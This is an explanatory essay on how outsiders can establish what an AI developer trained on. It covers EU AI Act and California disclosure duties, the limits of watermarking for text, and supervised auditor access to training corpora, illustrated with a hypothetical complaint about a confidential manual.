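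An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives infringing responses, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion does not bind the court, but if the court follows it, saved responses and the prompts that produced them would be the most important evidence in such cases.

### What developers have to disclose

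OpenAI's admission that it had trained on the lyrics made GEMA's case much easier. Without such an admission, an accuser has to rely on what the law requires developers to publish.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. Under the European Commission's template, they must name large public data sets, describe other sources, such as licensed and user data, and list the top 10 percent of the web domains they crawled, by amount of content. Small companies can list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers do not have to list individual pages, and they can state the amount of text in very broad ranges.

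If the newsletter's website is on the list, the manufacturer knows that the developer crawled it. This makes it more likely, even before any test, that the developer used the manual. But the developer may not have collected the page with the manual, or may have filtered it out later. If the website is missing, it may have been too small for the list. The manufacturer cannot search the text, and the summary does not give it access to the model.

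The Act also requires developers to keep more detailed technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office can request. A regulator could use it to learn where the data came from and how the developer selected it, but would still need the corpus itself to look for the manual.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers generative AI systems released since 2022. Developers must post a general summary of their data sets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, the period of collection, and whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information. A developer can say that the data includes both without naming any work. That statement fits almost any large chat model, so it is very weak evidence that the developer used the manual. The law also does not give outsiders the data or the token probabilities they would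 need for a test.

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required developers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market had until December 2. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* explains that the marks have to be effective and reliable only as far as is technically feasible. A Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they will comply, exempts text of under 200 tokens. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, puts this at roughly 150 words, so the disputed 60-word paragraph would be exempt on its own, but the whole 200-word reply would not.

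The law also exempts standard editing, such as correcting grammar (Stan, 2026, *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*). A missing mark therefore does not prove that a developer broke the rules.

Of these rules, only Article 50 creates something an outsider could test, and only with access to the developer's detector. When Stan wrote in August 2026, Anthropic had released neither its algorithm nor a detector. It now offers a detector only as a private preview, while "Watermarks Without Verification" calls for much more. A developer could also dispute a positive result by arguing that someone forged the watermark. United Nations University cites researchers at ETH Zurich who forged watermarks on human writing with more than 80 percent success for under $50, although they attacked older watermarking methods, not Claude's.

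Even a reliable detector would be useless in a dispute over training data, because a mark identifies only the model that processed the text.

### Opening the corpus to auditors

An auditor who could search the training corpus could often find out in seconds whether the developer had trained on a document. She could also confirm which similar documents the developer had not used, and calibrate a membership test on them. If the complaint is about hazardous text, she could count the copies and check whether the developer's filter had removed them. Access can also help an innocent developer, which otherwise has little way to prove that it did not train on a document.

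Developers object that their data is a trade secret. A competitor could save a lot of work by copying a developer's choice of documents. The AI company xAI made a similar argument when it sued in December 2025 to block California's law, which requires developers to disclose far less than the full corpus.

Privacy is a more serious objection. Web pages contain personal information, and fine-tuning data may include users' private conversations, so every additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. Access could also create security problems, because a corpus may contain hazardous documents and knowing its exact wording would make it easier to extract memorized passages from the model.

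These are good reasons not to publish a corpus, but much weaker reasons to stop an auditor from searching it under supervision. The highest level of access in Charnock and colleagues' scheme includes controlled queries of the training data. For the ostrelline complaint, the auditor could submit the manual and receive the number of matches and a few words around each one. The corpus would stay on the developer's computers, and the software would log every query. Because the manual is also confidential, a neutral expert could run the search so that neither side sees the other's documents.

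Supervised access can still go wrong if the developer controls the computers. In The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, OpenAI gave the newspaper's lawyers and experts two virtual machines for searching its training data. In November 2024, the lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the search results on one of them, after more than 150 hours of searching. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original file names and folders. The lawyers did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the results deliberately, and OpenAI blamed a settings change that the lawyers had requested. A court could avoid such disputes by having the auditor save her results on a separate machine.

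A search of the training data can show that a developer used a particular text, but settling a dispute about harm also requires the model's weights and enough computing power to estimate the text's influence or retrain the model. The auditor could run these calculations on the developer's computers and take away only the scores. Because attribution methods often give conflicting results, both sides should agree on the method before anyone sees a result.

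The auditor also has to know that she is searching the real training data. A developer could calculate a hash of every document as it enters training, then publish a single hash of the whole list. This would reveal nothing about the documents, but if the developer later deleted the manual from the list, the list would no longer match the published hash. A matching hash would not show that the list was complete when the hash was published. To look for gaps, the auditor can prompt the model for long passages that it has memorized and search the data for them. If the model reproduces pages of a chemistry handbook that the search cannot find even in altered form, she should ask the developer what else it trained on.
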